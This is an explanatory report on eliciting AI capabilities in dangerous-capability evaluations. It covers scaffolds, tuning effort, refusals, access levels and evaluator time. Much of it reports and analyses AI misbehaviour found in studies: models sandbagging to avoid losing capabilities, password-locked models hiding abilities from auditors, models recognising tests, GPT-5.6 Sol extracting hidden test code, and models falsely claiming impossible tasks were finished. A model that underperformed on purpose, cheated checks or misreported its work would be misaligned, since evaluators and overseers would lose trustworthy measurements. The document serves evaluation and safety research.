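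The scaffold can matter more on long tasks. Good context management makes no difference to a model that answers after five steps, but it may determine whether a model succeeds when the record of its work no longer fits in its context window. This probably explains why compaction helped GPT-5.5 on the cyber ranges. A model that already solves nearly every task has little to gain from a better setup, however long the tasks are.

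Averages can hide large differences too. In Vats and Golev's test, OpenHands-SDK and OpenCode had the same overall pass rates for both models. But on the eight tasks that asked for a program written from scratch, OpenHands-SDK succeeded in 69% of attempts and OpenCode in 38%. Each figure covers just 16 attempts, so the difference may be partly luck, but an evaluator interested in one kind of task shouldn't rely on the overall pass rates.

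Chance and selection make the published gaps look larger than they are. If three equally good scaffolds run the same tasks, their scores will nearly always differ by chance, which produces a gap between the best and the worst. Researchers also tend to quote their largest gap. The 28-point gap for Opus is the largest of ten in the GAIA test, and the smallest was 3 points. But small experiments can also miss real effects. With 50 tasks, each task is worth 2 points, and the 95% interval for the 8-point gap between Goose and OpenCode ran from 0 to 18.

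### Unequal effort

Tuning creates a new problem if some models get more of it than others. Kwa and colleagues spent about two to three engineer-weeks on elicitation for each of o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They made at most minor changes for the other models, and acknowledge that some of these may be more capable than their results show.

The extra work may not have distorted the comparison much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran in the same basic scaffold as most of the other models, so improvements made for Sonnet could have helped them too. The work on o1 is more likely to have distorted the comparison, because o1 ran in Triframe and most of the others didn't. We can't tell how GPT-4o would have done after three weeks of similar work.

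For a trend, underestimating all models equally is much less serious than making an error that grows or shrinks over time. Kwa and colleagues estimated when AI would be able to do tasks that take a person a month. Halving every model's time horizon would delay that date by only about 0.6 years, while a delay of 4.8 years would result if horizons took twice as long to double.

Suppose horizons really double every seven months, so that they grow almost elevenfold over two years. If evaluators elicit the older model fully but elicit only half of the newer model's horizon, they will measure a bit more than fivefold growth and conclude that horizons double about every ten months. Conversely, evaluators have good reasons to spend their time on the newest models, which may be the most dangerous, but if they neglect the older ones, progress will look faster than it is.

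### Testing the compromises

One compromise is to run every model in the same small set of scaffolds and report each model's best score. OpenAI accepts a fixed set for comparisons if the evaluators choose it in advance. In the invented example, A would get 60 and B 63, so the result would no longer depend on whether the team preferred X or Y.

The scaffolds need to be different enough to suit different models. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested each of four scaffolds with several models on up to six benchmarks. OpenCode did best overall, but the ranking of the scaffolds varied by model and benchmark. Three scaffolds that all use a simple loop and the same tools might therefore add little protection.

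Hardy and colleagues give a formula that shows why more scaffolds can be worth more than more tasks. They measure how reliably a test ranks models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Even with an unlimited number of tasks from one benchmark, the reliability can't exceed:

M / (M + I/s)

M is the variance from lasting differences between models, I is the variance from models suiting some scaffolds better than others, and s is the number of scaffolds. If M and I are equal, the limit is 0.5 with one scaffold, 0.67 with two and 0.8 with four. Hardy and colleagues studied 22 benchmarks and estimate that adding unlimited tasks without adding scaffolds would raise reliability by at most about 0.1.

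They also estimated how well the rankings from two scaffolds agree. The values ran from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another, so a shared scaffold may be fine for some tests and nearly useless for others. Nine of the benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds each, which makes these estimates uncertain. The formula also assumes that evaluators average scores across scaffolds instead of taking the best one.

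Taking the best score introduces its own upward bias. If a model would solve 50% of tasks in either of two scaffolds, and each test has 100 independent tasks, the better score will be about 53% on average. With five scaffolds, it will be about 56%. The bias is roughly the same for every model if all get the same number of scaffolds. Evaluators can avoid it by choosing the scaffold on development tasks and measuring the score on separate test tasks.

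Another compromise is to test each model in its developer's own agent as a minimum. OpenAI asks evaluators to run at least a baseline of its models in Codex, because users are likely to rely on it. Evaluators can then try their own scaffolds as well and keep the best result. Including Claude Code in this way would have raised Opus 4.5's score on SWE-bench Pro from 45.9% to 55.4%, but including the developer's agent would have made little difference in METR's tests.

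A floor takes little work to set and shows when an evaluator's scaffold does worse than a product anyone can use. It doesn't show how much further a determined user could get. It may also favour companies that have put more work into their agents, which is acceptable when estimating what their customers can do but not when comparing the models. OpenAI's advice on comparing coding agents suggests using Codex as the shared scaffold for every company's models. Codex is open source and convenient, but it isn't a neutral choice because OpenAI has optimised it for its own models.

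Evaluators can also give each model the same amount of tuning time. This deals directly with the problem in METR's early work, but at two to three engineer-weeks per model, the 14 models in METR's 2026 update would take 28 to 42 engineer-weeks. Equal time also doesn't guarantee equally good elicitation. A team that has worked with Claude models for a year knows how they tend to behave, and will get more out of a week with a new Claude model than with an unfamiliar one. With another model, further changes may stop helping after only a day.

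A time limit is still better than letting whoever finds a particular model interesting decide how much to tune it. If the team doesn't have weeks for each model, it could run a fixed set of scaffolds and the developer's agent on the development tasks, then spend two days on each model's most common failures. On the test tasks, it would run each model with its best setup and also with one scaffold shared by all models. Publishing both scores, along with the hours spent on each model, would let readers see whether the models' ranking depends on the tuning.

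## Refusals, deliberate underperformance and cheating

Even a well-tuned setup gives a misleading score if the model doesn't honestly try to solve the tasks. A model that refuses or deliberately does badly will score below its ability, while one that cheats may score above it.

### How refusals lower a score

Most refusals are easy to recognise in a transcript because the model says it won't help. Others are harder to recognise. A model may answer a biology question in general terms but leave out the step the question was about, or an agent may work on a hacking task for an hour and stop when it reaches the attack.

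Sometimes the model answers, but a separate filter blocks the answer. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI has another AI model check responses about cybersecurity and block the high-risk ones. An evaluator testing the public version might get no answer even though the model wrote a good one.

If the scoring script counts refusals as wrong, the score mixes ability with willingness to answer. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 questions and gets 28 of the other 40 right. Its raw score is 28%. Its refusal-corrected score, which counts only the questions it answered, is 28/40 = 70%. If it had answered everything, it could have scored anywhere from 28% to 88%, depending on how many of the 60 refused questions it got right.

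The corrected score is a good estimate only if the refused questions are about as hard as the others. They may well be harder, since a model trained to refuse dangerous requests will probably refuse the most specialised questions. SecureBio, which tests models' knowledge of biology, had this problem on a human pathology test and a molecular biology test. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions. On the rest, they scored higher than the unreleased model SecureBio was assessing. We can't tell which model knows more biology, because they didn't all answer the same questions. Comparing them only on questions that every model answered would be fairer, but at a 90% refusal rate few would be left.

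OpenAI asks evaluators to report whether refusals affected the result and how many attempts the refusals compromised. A reader can use that number to work out the range above.

A better solution is to test a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful requests. It answers questions that the public version would refuse, so evaluators don't have to guess how well the model could answer them. Evaluators ask for this version because refusals are weak evidence of what a determined attacker could get. According to OpenAI, UK AISI's experts needed only six hours to develop their universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5.

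The extra training that produces a helpful-only model may also damage it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK AISI exercise in which testers trained several models to stop refusing. Refusals fell to nearly zero, but scores on most other tests fell too. A developer with more time would presumably do better. Evaluators can check for damage by running the original and helpful-only models on harmless tasks. If the helpful-only model does worse, its scores on dangerous tasks are probably too low.

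Taylor and colleagues also warn that training a model against open refusals might leave hidden refusals in place, where the model gives a poor answer instead of declining.

### Models built to hide an ability

Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged in tests, underperforming to avoid losing capabilities so that it could better achieve a long-term goal. Goals that Apollo put in the model's instructions strongly influenced its deceptive behaviour.

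If a model writes out a plan to underperform in its chain of thought, a reader can find it in the transcript. Otherwise the reader sees only the mistakes, and a deliberate mistake can look exactly like an honest one. This makes deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, hard to study in ordinary models. When an elicitation technique raises a score from 40% to 60%, researchers don't know whether the model could have reached 80%.

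Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, got around this by building models whose hidden ability they could measure. They trained a model to give a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model's answers otherwise. Researchers can then try to recover the ability without the password, and use the password afterwards to see how much they missed.

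Fine-tuning worked well on these models. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single correct solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because one letter gives the model much less to learn from. Poor examples limited the recovery, no matter how many Greenblatt and colleagues used. This could become a serious problem once models know more than the people writing the examples.

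### The Elicitation Game

Hofstätter and colleagues built a tougher kind of test model for *The Elicitation Game* using circuit-breaking, a technique that changes the model's internal processing as well as its answers when the password is missing. They then compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering (altering the model's internal signals while it runs).

On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability of both the ordinary password-locked models and the circuit-broken ones, but steering did not. On a coding task, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken models. Combining techniques seemed to help. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever possible, though it requires more access than prompting.

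An evaluator who recovers an ability with prompts on a multiple-choice test therefore shouldn't assume that the same prompts will work on longer tasks. Most of the hacking and autonomy evaluations that developers use to decide how to release a model consist of long tasks.

### Trying to catch sandbagging models

In UK AISI's exercise, the testers didn't know which models were hiding something. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. A second team had to identify them, first without any training of the models and then with it. Taylor and colleagues report these verdicts:

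| Model | What it did | Verdict without training | Verdict with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks by imitating a weaker model | Harmless (wrong) | Sandbagging (right) |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking puzzles | Sandbagging (right) | Harmless (wrong) |
| Baobab | Harmless, but overused double negatives | Sandbagging (wrong) | Sandbagging (wrong) |
| Maple | Harmless, but sometimes switched languages | Sandbagging (wrong) | Harmless (right) |
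| Yew | Harmless small model, padded to look larger | Sandbagging (wrong) | Sandbagging (wrong) |

The testers judged one model correctly after 160 person-hours and two after another 80. Tossing a coin for each model would have given two or three correct judgments on average. After the first phase, the testers wrote that Cedar was the only model they were confident should be deployed.

They had relied mostly on prompts, hoping that a sandbagging model would improve much more than a harmless one. They tried worked examples and sixteen different sets of instructions, including Bible verses. But the harmless models also improved, each with different prompts, and Cedar improved less than some of them. The method succeeded only with Oak, which gained 8 points on the hacking puzzles.

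Reading transcripts didn't help much either. Cedar's mistakes looked like those of the weaker model it imitated. Yew repeated commands that had already failed, which seemed suspicious for a model of its apparent size but was normal for its actual, smaller size. An AI system that read the transcripts even treated Baobab's 49.9% accuracy as a possible sign that Baobab was aiming for a middling score.

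The testers also used probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal signals. The probes gave Cedar high scores on many tasks, but the testers didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them. Baobab's double negatives also triggered the probes.

Once training was allowed, the testers fine-tuned a model on a single correct solution to a task and measured the improvement. This exposed Cedar. They ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking puzzles, but a later analysis found that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points, while the password raises it by only 13. The training must therefore have done more than remove the sandbagging, so the size of a gain doesn't show how much a model was underperforming. Harmless models improved too. Baobab, for example, gained 10 points on difficult science questions.

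Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. Removing it is enough for someone who only wants to know what a model can do, since they can train the model and use the higher score. But someone deciding whether to trust the model also needs to know why the first score was low. The training must also use the relevant task, since training Oak on other tasks left its hacking score unchanged.

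### Intervening in attention heads

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, looked for signs of sandbagging inside four models. They gave each model the same 400 questions twice, once with instructions to answer correctly and once with an incentive to fail. A large model has hundreds or thousands of attention heads, small components that draw information from other parts of the text. The researchers measured which heads' outputs varied together and sorted the heads into groups.

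When the models sandbagged, the heads in each group were less strongly connected. This happened with all four models and all four methods of grouping. Rewording the honest instructions had a smaller effect. Niyigaba and colleagues then switched off the heads that had lost the most connections. In a larger test with Mistral-24B, this raised the sandbagging model's score by 12 to 18 points, depending on how they measured the connections. Switching off randomly chosen heads from the same layers lowered the score slightly.

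They also trained small adjustments to the selected heads and compared this with other techniques on Mistral versions of the two kinds of test model from *The Elicitation Game*. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without the password:

| Technique | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
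| Ordinary fine-tuning | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Training selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

Worked examples easily beat ordinary fine-tuning on the password-locked models, which seems to contradict the advice to fine-tune whenever possible. The number of training examples may explain this. Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds of examples for multiple-choice questions, while Niyigaba and colleagues describe comparisons with as few as four or sixteen, and their fine-tuning results also varied a lot between runs. Evaluators who have only a few examples should probably try both techniques and keep the better score.

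The attention-head method would be hard to use on an unfamiliar model. It requires access to the model's internals and a sample of honest behaviour for comparison, which an evaluator who suspects sandbagging doesn't have. For the locked models, Niyigaba and colleagues partly restored the ability and used the resulting behaviour as the honest sample. They also say they haven't shown that the changes in connections cause sandbagging.

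### How realistic the test models are

In some ways, password-locked models are harder to catch than a model that starts sandbagging by itself. They are trained to underperform automatically, so their chain of thought contains no plan to do so. A model that sandbags without such training would have to work out when to fail, by how much, and which mistakes would look believable, and it might well write some of this in its chain of thought. Taylor and colleagues think it likely that today's models couldn't reliably hide their sandbagging without special training, but they give no strong assurance of this.

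In other ways, password-locked models are probably easier to deal with, because they don't resist fine-tuning. A model with its own reasons to hide an ability might perform well during training and fail again afterwards. If evaluators used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's better answers, the model could avoid giving any good answers to reward.

Sandbagging can be less convincing when a prompt tells the model to do it. Given an incentive to fail, Llama-3.3-70B scored 6.5% on ARC-Challenge, a science test on which guessing would give about 25%. A model that still chooses answers must know many of the right ones to score that far below chance, so a careful sandbagger would aim for a more plausible score.

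The auditing game also used only two sandbagging models in its main round, both based on Llama-3.3-70B, and its tasks had clear right answers. Cedar is still proof that a model can hide an ability from a small team that reads its transcripts and tries many prompts. The success of fine-tuning is less reassuring, because training on a single example might not work on a model that sandbags without having been deliberately trained to.

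### When the model suspects a test

Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately underperform, in a scenario where high scores might lead the developers to remove some of its abilities or block its release. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 answered every question correctly on two of the tests. On a third, which gave it an incentive to score below 50%, it scored 99.6%. It was the first OpenAI model Apollo had tested that didn't sandbag on any of these tasks.

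However, when the model had an incentive to fail the third test, its reasoning in 52% of samples showed moderate or stronger signs that it thought this was a test of its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend). No samples without the incentive showed such signs. In some of its reasoning, the model explicitly called it a sandbagging or deception test.

The accuracy shows that GPT-5.5 could answer these questions and didn't hide this ability in Apollo's scenario, but not whether it would hide an ability in hacking or biology, or in a situation it believed was real. The 52% shows that the model often recognized the scenario as a test, and the comparison with 0% suggests that it did so because of the incentive. These figures don't show that GPT-5.5 would have failed on purpose if it had believed the scenario was real.

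In the other 48% of samples, GPT-5.5 didn't write that it suspected a test. Even if every wrong answer came from these samples, it would still have got more than 99% of them right. This is some evidence that it wouldn't have underperformed if it hadn't suspected a test. But a model can suspect a test without writing so, and GPT-5.5 may have suspected one in more than 52% of samples.

Across all of Apollo's tests, GPT-5.5 showed awareness of being tested in 22.1% of samples, compared with 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for an early version of GPT-5.3-Codex. So there are at least two possible reasons why GPT-5.5 didn't sandbag: it may be less inclined to, or it may be better at recognising the test.

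Awareness can make other tests hard to interpret. According to Ivanov, Apollo cited it as a reason it couldn't properly evaluate the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI found that a model late in its capability training reasoned so elaborately about how it was being graded that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was in an alignment test.

A model's awareness that it is being tested is less of a problem for capability tests, because success shows the ability either way. Awareness matters mainly when the model fails, because the evaluator then has to consider whether the failure was deliberate.

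### Cheating and the two GPT-5.4 estimates

Reward hacking means getting a high score through a shortcut that doesn't show the ability being tested. In METR's programming tests, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) counts both as cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids.

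Cheating is now common. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports it in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Cheating can be hard to notice, because the scoring script records it as an ordinary success and nobody has an obvious reason to read the transcript. Signs include an agent looking through files it doesn't need or solving a long task in very few steps.

METR looks for cheating in about 1,000 runs per evaluation. It uses AI models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores.

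According to OpenAI, this review cut the estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon from about 13 hours to about 6, after METR stopped giving credit for successes that came from cheating. The lower figure is a better measure of what the model showed it could do, but it may still be wrong, because a run in which the model cheats doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

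With GPT-5.6 Sol, the problem became too large to correct for. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
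| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | |

An invented example shows how the estimates can differ so much. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, cheats on eight, and solves one of the other two. It scores 10% if the cheating runs count as failures, 50% if evaluators discard them, and 90% if they count as successes.

Counting runs in which the model cheated as failures assumes that it couldn't have solved any of these tasks honestly, which is probably too harsh. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding them also affects the result, because it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The resulting interval extended up to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

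Even the 11.3-hour estimate could be too high, because any cheating that METR missed still counts as a success. METR considered none of the three figures robust, so it relied on the long-term trend and on other test results from OpenAI to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't significantly ahead of other leading models.

When a model cheats, the best remedy is to fix the loophole and rerun the task to see whether the model can solve it honestly. This takes time, and the model may find another loophole. When METR updated its tasks in January 2026, it changed or removed some because they were easy to cheat on, but GPT-5.6 Sol still cheated on the updated version.

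A cheating run can also reveal an ability other than the one the evaluators meant to measure. Extracting hidden source code, for example, takes some hacking skill. If the claim is about what an attacker could do, evaluators should report such a run separately instead of only recording a failure.

### Why better elicitation can mean more cheating

Many elicitation techniques give a model more opportunity or more reason to cheat. A larger token budget gives it time to explore its environment and come across the scoring files, and better tools help it read them. An instruction never to give up may work well when a task is hard but possible, but if the task is broken, cheating or lying may be the only way left to appear successful. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished an impossible programming task in 29% of samples in one of Apollo's tests, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4.

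Repeated attempts make cheating more likely. If a model cheats in 5% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it cheats at least once in eight attempts is 1 − 0.95⁸ = 34%. A scaffold that keeps the answer with the highest test score tends to select an attempt in which the model cheated.

This reasoning is plausible, but METR's results don't show how much each technique adds. METR says only that it believes the scaffold's prompts and the task's exact wording can affect how often a model cheats. Evaluators could tell the model which shortcuts are not allowed, although a broad warning might also discourage legitimate solutions.

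Evaluators can measure the effect of each change by counting honest successes before and after it. Suppose a model honestly solves 20 of 50 development tasks. With a larger budget and a prompt that urges it to keep trying, it passes 28, but a review finds that it cheated on 10 of them. The score has risen by 8 tasks, while honest successes have fallen from 20 to 18. A team that reads only the failed runs will miss the cheating, keep the new setup and report an improvement.

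## What access each technique needs

Outside evaluators can improve a prompt or a scaffold without much help, but only the developer can supply a helpful-only model or let them train the model. The developer also decides how fast they can send requests and how long their access lasts. Each technique needs something different:

| What evaluators want to do | Access to the model | Other help from the developer |
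|---|---|---|
| Improve prompts and worked examples | Queries with high rate limits, and a version that doesn't change | Advice on prompt format and reasoning settings |
| Add tools or change the scaffold | The same, including tool calls | Advice on tool formats and memory, or the developer's own scaffold |
| Run long or repeated attempts | Even higher rate limits | Computing credits |
| Find out why a run failed | The raw chain of thought | Staff who answer questions about errors |
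| Separate refusal from inability | A helpful-only model, with filters switched off | A list of any safeguards still active |
| Measure how likely an answer is | Log-probabilities | None |
| Train away bad habits or sandbagging | A fine-tuning interface that accepts the evaluators' data | Advice on the format of training examples |
| Look for hidden ability inside the model | Activations, and sometimes permission to change them | Some details of the model's architecture |

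Rate limits cap how much text a customer can send and receive per minute. Suppose a team runs 50 tasks ten times each, and each run uses 10 million tokens, for a total of 5 billion. At 2 million tokens per minute, this takes less than two days. At 200,000 tokens per minute, it takes 17 days, so a team with two weeks of access couldn't finish one round, let alone change the prompt and try again.

The model also has to stay the same between rounds. OpenAI (2024) tested two late versions of o1-preview on hacking puzzles for the o1 system card, the safety report published with the models. The near-final version solved 26.7% of the high-school puzzles and the final one solved 43.0%. If OpenAI had switched versions while an outside team was trying a new prompt, the team might have credited the prompt with a 16-point gain. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary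 for effective external evaluation*, suggest giving each version an arbitrary ID that would identify it without revealing anything else.

Evaluators need the raw chain of thought to diagnose failures because a summary may leave out the step that went wrong. If an agent submits a wrong password, for example, its reasoning may show that it misread a tool's output, or that it knew the password was probably wrong and stopped anyway. The first problem calls for a better tool and the second for a better prompt.

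For refusals, evaluators often need both of the changes in the table, since either the model or a filter may block an answer.

Fine-tuning on dangerous topics requires an interface that accepts training examples about hacking or biology. The simplest kind of fine-tuning trains the model to imitate examples, and METR had access only to this kind for its 2024 experiment. Evaluators who want to train in other ways may also need to choose the loss function, the quantity that training tries to reduce.

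Advice is comparatively easy for the developer to provide. In the GAIA test, an error in Anthropic's web-page tool ended 314 attempts, and an engineer who knew the tool might have recognised the cause from a single transcript.

### What log-probabilities add

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and log-probabilities are the logarithms of these numbers. If a model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.3, an evaluator can read this number directly instead of asking the question many times. This makes the average score more precise. With n questions and K sampled answers to each, the variance of the average is:

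(B + W/K) / n

B is the variance in the chance of success between questions, and W is the average variance from sampling an answer to one question. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of success on half of 100 questions and an 80% chance on the other half. Then B is 0.09 and W is 0.16. With one answer per question, the standard error is 5 percentage points. Reading the probabilities removes W and reduces the error to 3 points. With sampling alone, evaluators would need 16 answers per question to get the error close to 3 points.

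Reading log-probabilities works less well for a model that reasons before answering, because the probability of its answer depends on the particular reasoning it wrote. An agent's success on a long task has no single probability to read. Log-probabilities therefore help much more with short questions than with most hacking and autonomy tests.

### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time. It combines these into three access levels. At AL1 (black-box access), evaluators can query the model and see its outputs but not its internals. AL2 (grey-box access) adds some internal signals and limited fine-tuning. AL3 (white-box access) lets evaluators inspect and change the internals.

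| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries, versions saved during training, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluators' data, control over how the model picks tokens, log-probabilities, the filters' responses | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning with a custom loss function, direct access to the filters |
| Information | System prompt, the model's tools and permissions, sensitive topics in the training data, how safeguards work and perform, brief statements about internal tests | Settings used when the model runs, connections to tools and data, detailed methods of internal tests | Design of the developer's scaffold, full internal reports and transcripts, detailed contents of the training data, data used for safety training |
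| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

Gradients show how a small change to each weight or input would change the model's output. The 20-day figure comes from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the three levels are meant to help interpret.

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and models that pose little risk, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for larger jumps where the decision to release depends on the test. They don't expect a developer to give the same level of access in every respect. A company worried about its training secrets could disclose little about the data and still allow fine-tuning.

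*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the same three levels but puts the raw chain of thought and the system prompt at AL2. An evaluator who reports "AL1 access" may therefore have read the model's reasoning or only its answers, depending on which definition they used. It is safer for evaluators to list what the developer provided.

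### What evaluators can do at AL1

Most manual elicitation is possible with AL1 access. Evaluators can rewrite prompts, build tools and scaffolds, raise token budgets, select among repeated attempts, and read transcripts to sort failures. They can also get around most refusals, because AL1 includes helpful-only versions of the model and the ability to switch off the filters.

The main limit of AL1 access is that evaluators can't train the model. METR's guidelines count some fine-tuning as basic elicitation, but the limit matters less for current models, which have mostly learned to follow instructions and use tools before an evaluator sees them. It matters more if a model may be sandbagging. In UK AISI's auditing game, the testers identified Cedar only after training it, and only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken models' hidden coding ability. Evaluators with AL1 access can report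 that they found no sign of sandbagging, but they can't use training, the most effective method for removing it.

AL2 allows fine-tuning but not access to activations, so probes and steering require AL3. This order seems reasonable for elicitation, since training has done better than steering in most tests on models with hidden abilities.

Charnock and colleagues put the design of the developer's scaffold at AL3 because it may contain trade secrets and details that attackers could exploit. This placement is harder to justify, because the design could be more useful than gradients to someone improving an agent by hand, and sharing it doesn't expose the model's weights. OpenAI has published the code of its Codex scaffold. A developer could therefore offer AL1 access to the model along with its best scaffold, and an evaluator who doesn't plan to train or inspect the model would probably gain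 more from that than from full AL2 access.

The three levels also don't specify rate limits, computing credits or help from staff, so a developer could grant everything at AL1 and still make it impossible to run a long agent test properly.

### METR's evaluation of o1-preview

METR had only about five working days with o1-preview when it evaluated the model in 2024. It received o1-preview on 3 September and finished testing on 9 September. It had two weeks with an early version, which it received on 26 August, and it received the smaller o1-mini on 28 August.

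In a basic scaffold, o1-preview had trouble using tools and did worse than the best public models. But it seemed better than public models at making sensible plans, writing code in one step and suggesting corrections. METR changed the scaffold to use these strengths, for example by having the o1 models advise other models and by choosing among several options at each step. The resulting agents did about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best public model on these tasks, in METR's usual scaffold. The same changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models, which suggests they suited o1-preview in particular.

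According to OpenAI, METR did not set an upper bound on what the models could do because the models' reasoning and planning looked strong, a small amount of work on the scaffold had raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR thought only a small proportion of o1-preview's failures reflected fundamental limits, and it expected more compute or a little fine-tuning to improve results.

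A large gain shows that a scaffold helps, but if access ends while scores are still rising, the final score is less informative about the model's limit. Suppose a team raises a score from 20% to 35% in three days, then tries ten more ideas that don't help. The plateau is some evidence that 35% is near the limit, at least for the methods this team knows. If access ends on the third day instead, the team can't tell whether the next idea would have added another 15 points.

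METR gave an o1-preview agent seven difficult AI research tasks, and it made real progress on two. The agent performed somewhat worse than the best public model, but OpenAI's slow service made the comparison imprecise.

### How much time is enough

METR later did two to three weeks of work on o1. In 20 business days, one engineer could do that much work and have one or two weeks left for the final runs. Three engineers could put in the same hours in five days, but they would learn less, because each change depends on the results of the previous one.

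Charnock and colleagues think that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't build custom scaffolds, adapt their tests or rerun the ones that failed. They suggest that deeper access or more information can partly make up for a short evaluation. For example, internal test results could show an outside team where to start. But evaluators need time to read and use this information, so it helps less when the deadline is close.

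A disadvantage of a long evaluation is that the developer may keep training the model during those 20 days, so the evaluators' results could describe a version that nobody will use. The evaluators could rerun the finished setup on the final version, which takes far less time than developing the setup.

Sometimes the evaluator's staff time limits elicitation. When METR tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, it spent about one working day on elicitation for each, though the weights were public and it could have worked on them for as long as it liked. METR acknowledged that other scaffolds might have brought out much more capability.

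### The case for going deeper

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. Evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so their results depend heavily on which ones they think of. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

A password-locked model hides a capability unless the prompt contains a password. If the password is 20 random lower-case letters, there are about 2 × 10²⁸ possibilities, and no evaluator could find it by guessing. Fine-tuning works without the password, so a few dozen training examples may help the evaluator more than a billion extra queries.

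Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, argues that evaluators need deeper access because some models recognise when they are being tested. In an earlier experiment with OpenAI's o3, researchers edited the model's reasoning, which ordinary query access doesn't allow. Removing passages in which the model suspected a test raised the share of runs in which it acted covertly from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered the share from 24.5% to 18.6%.

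Reading the chain of thought may not be enough either. In 0.8% of cases, Anthropic's Mythos Preview wrote that it might be in a test, but tools that examined its internal signals found signs of unwritten suspicion in 6.5%. If the tools were right, someone who read only its reasoning would have missed most of the cases in which it suspected a test.

Apollo Research therefore asks for access to at least raw reasoning, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, and activations. It also asks that outside evaluators be able to use any version in which the developer can suppress the model's awareness of being tested. More generally, it asks that evaluators get access equivalent to what the developer's own testers had, unless the developer can show that evaluators don't need it. This last request seems the easiest to defend, because the developer has already built the tools and decided they were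 worth using.

The case for deeper access is stronger for some tests than for others. Apollo Research's evidence concerns what models tend to do, rather than what they can do. For capability tests, deeper access matters most when a model fails and the evaluators don't know why. Most of the evidence that training or tools that use a model's internals can recover hidden abilities comes from models that researchers built to hide them. Nobody has shown that access to activations would raise an ordinary model's score on long agent tasks as much as better tools or a larger budget would.

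Many of the people arguing for more access would also use it. Apollo Research tests models professionally, and Casper is a co-author of the paper by Charnock and colleagues. They may still be right, but a trial in which two teams test the same closed model with different levels of access would be more convincing than another argument. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box methods on closed models.

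### What developers could lose

Developers worry that evaluators will learn trade secrets, and even log-probabilities can reveal some. A model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary by multiplying an internal list of h numbers by a fixed matrix. The scores for 100,000 tokens can therefore vary in only h independent ways. Anyone who collects the full set of scores from more than h different prompts can count these ways and learn h, the model's internal width. Developers can make this harder by returning only a few probabilities. For a multiple-choice test, evaluators need only the probabilities of the four answer letters.

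An evaluator who works with several companies may also carry ideas from one to another without meaning to. Non-disclosure agreements help, but nobody can check what someone remembers.

A helpful-only model creates a different risk. A dishonest evaluator could use it to plan a real cyberattack, and a careless one could leak the jailbreaks or training data that removed the safeguards. Developers can vet the people involved, log what they do and give them accounts that expire automatically. Hurel and colleagues, whose work Google supported, recommend automatic expiry because stolen passwords and forgotten accounts are a danger at every level of access. But evaluators can't rerun a test after their accounts expire, even if someone questions the result.

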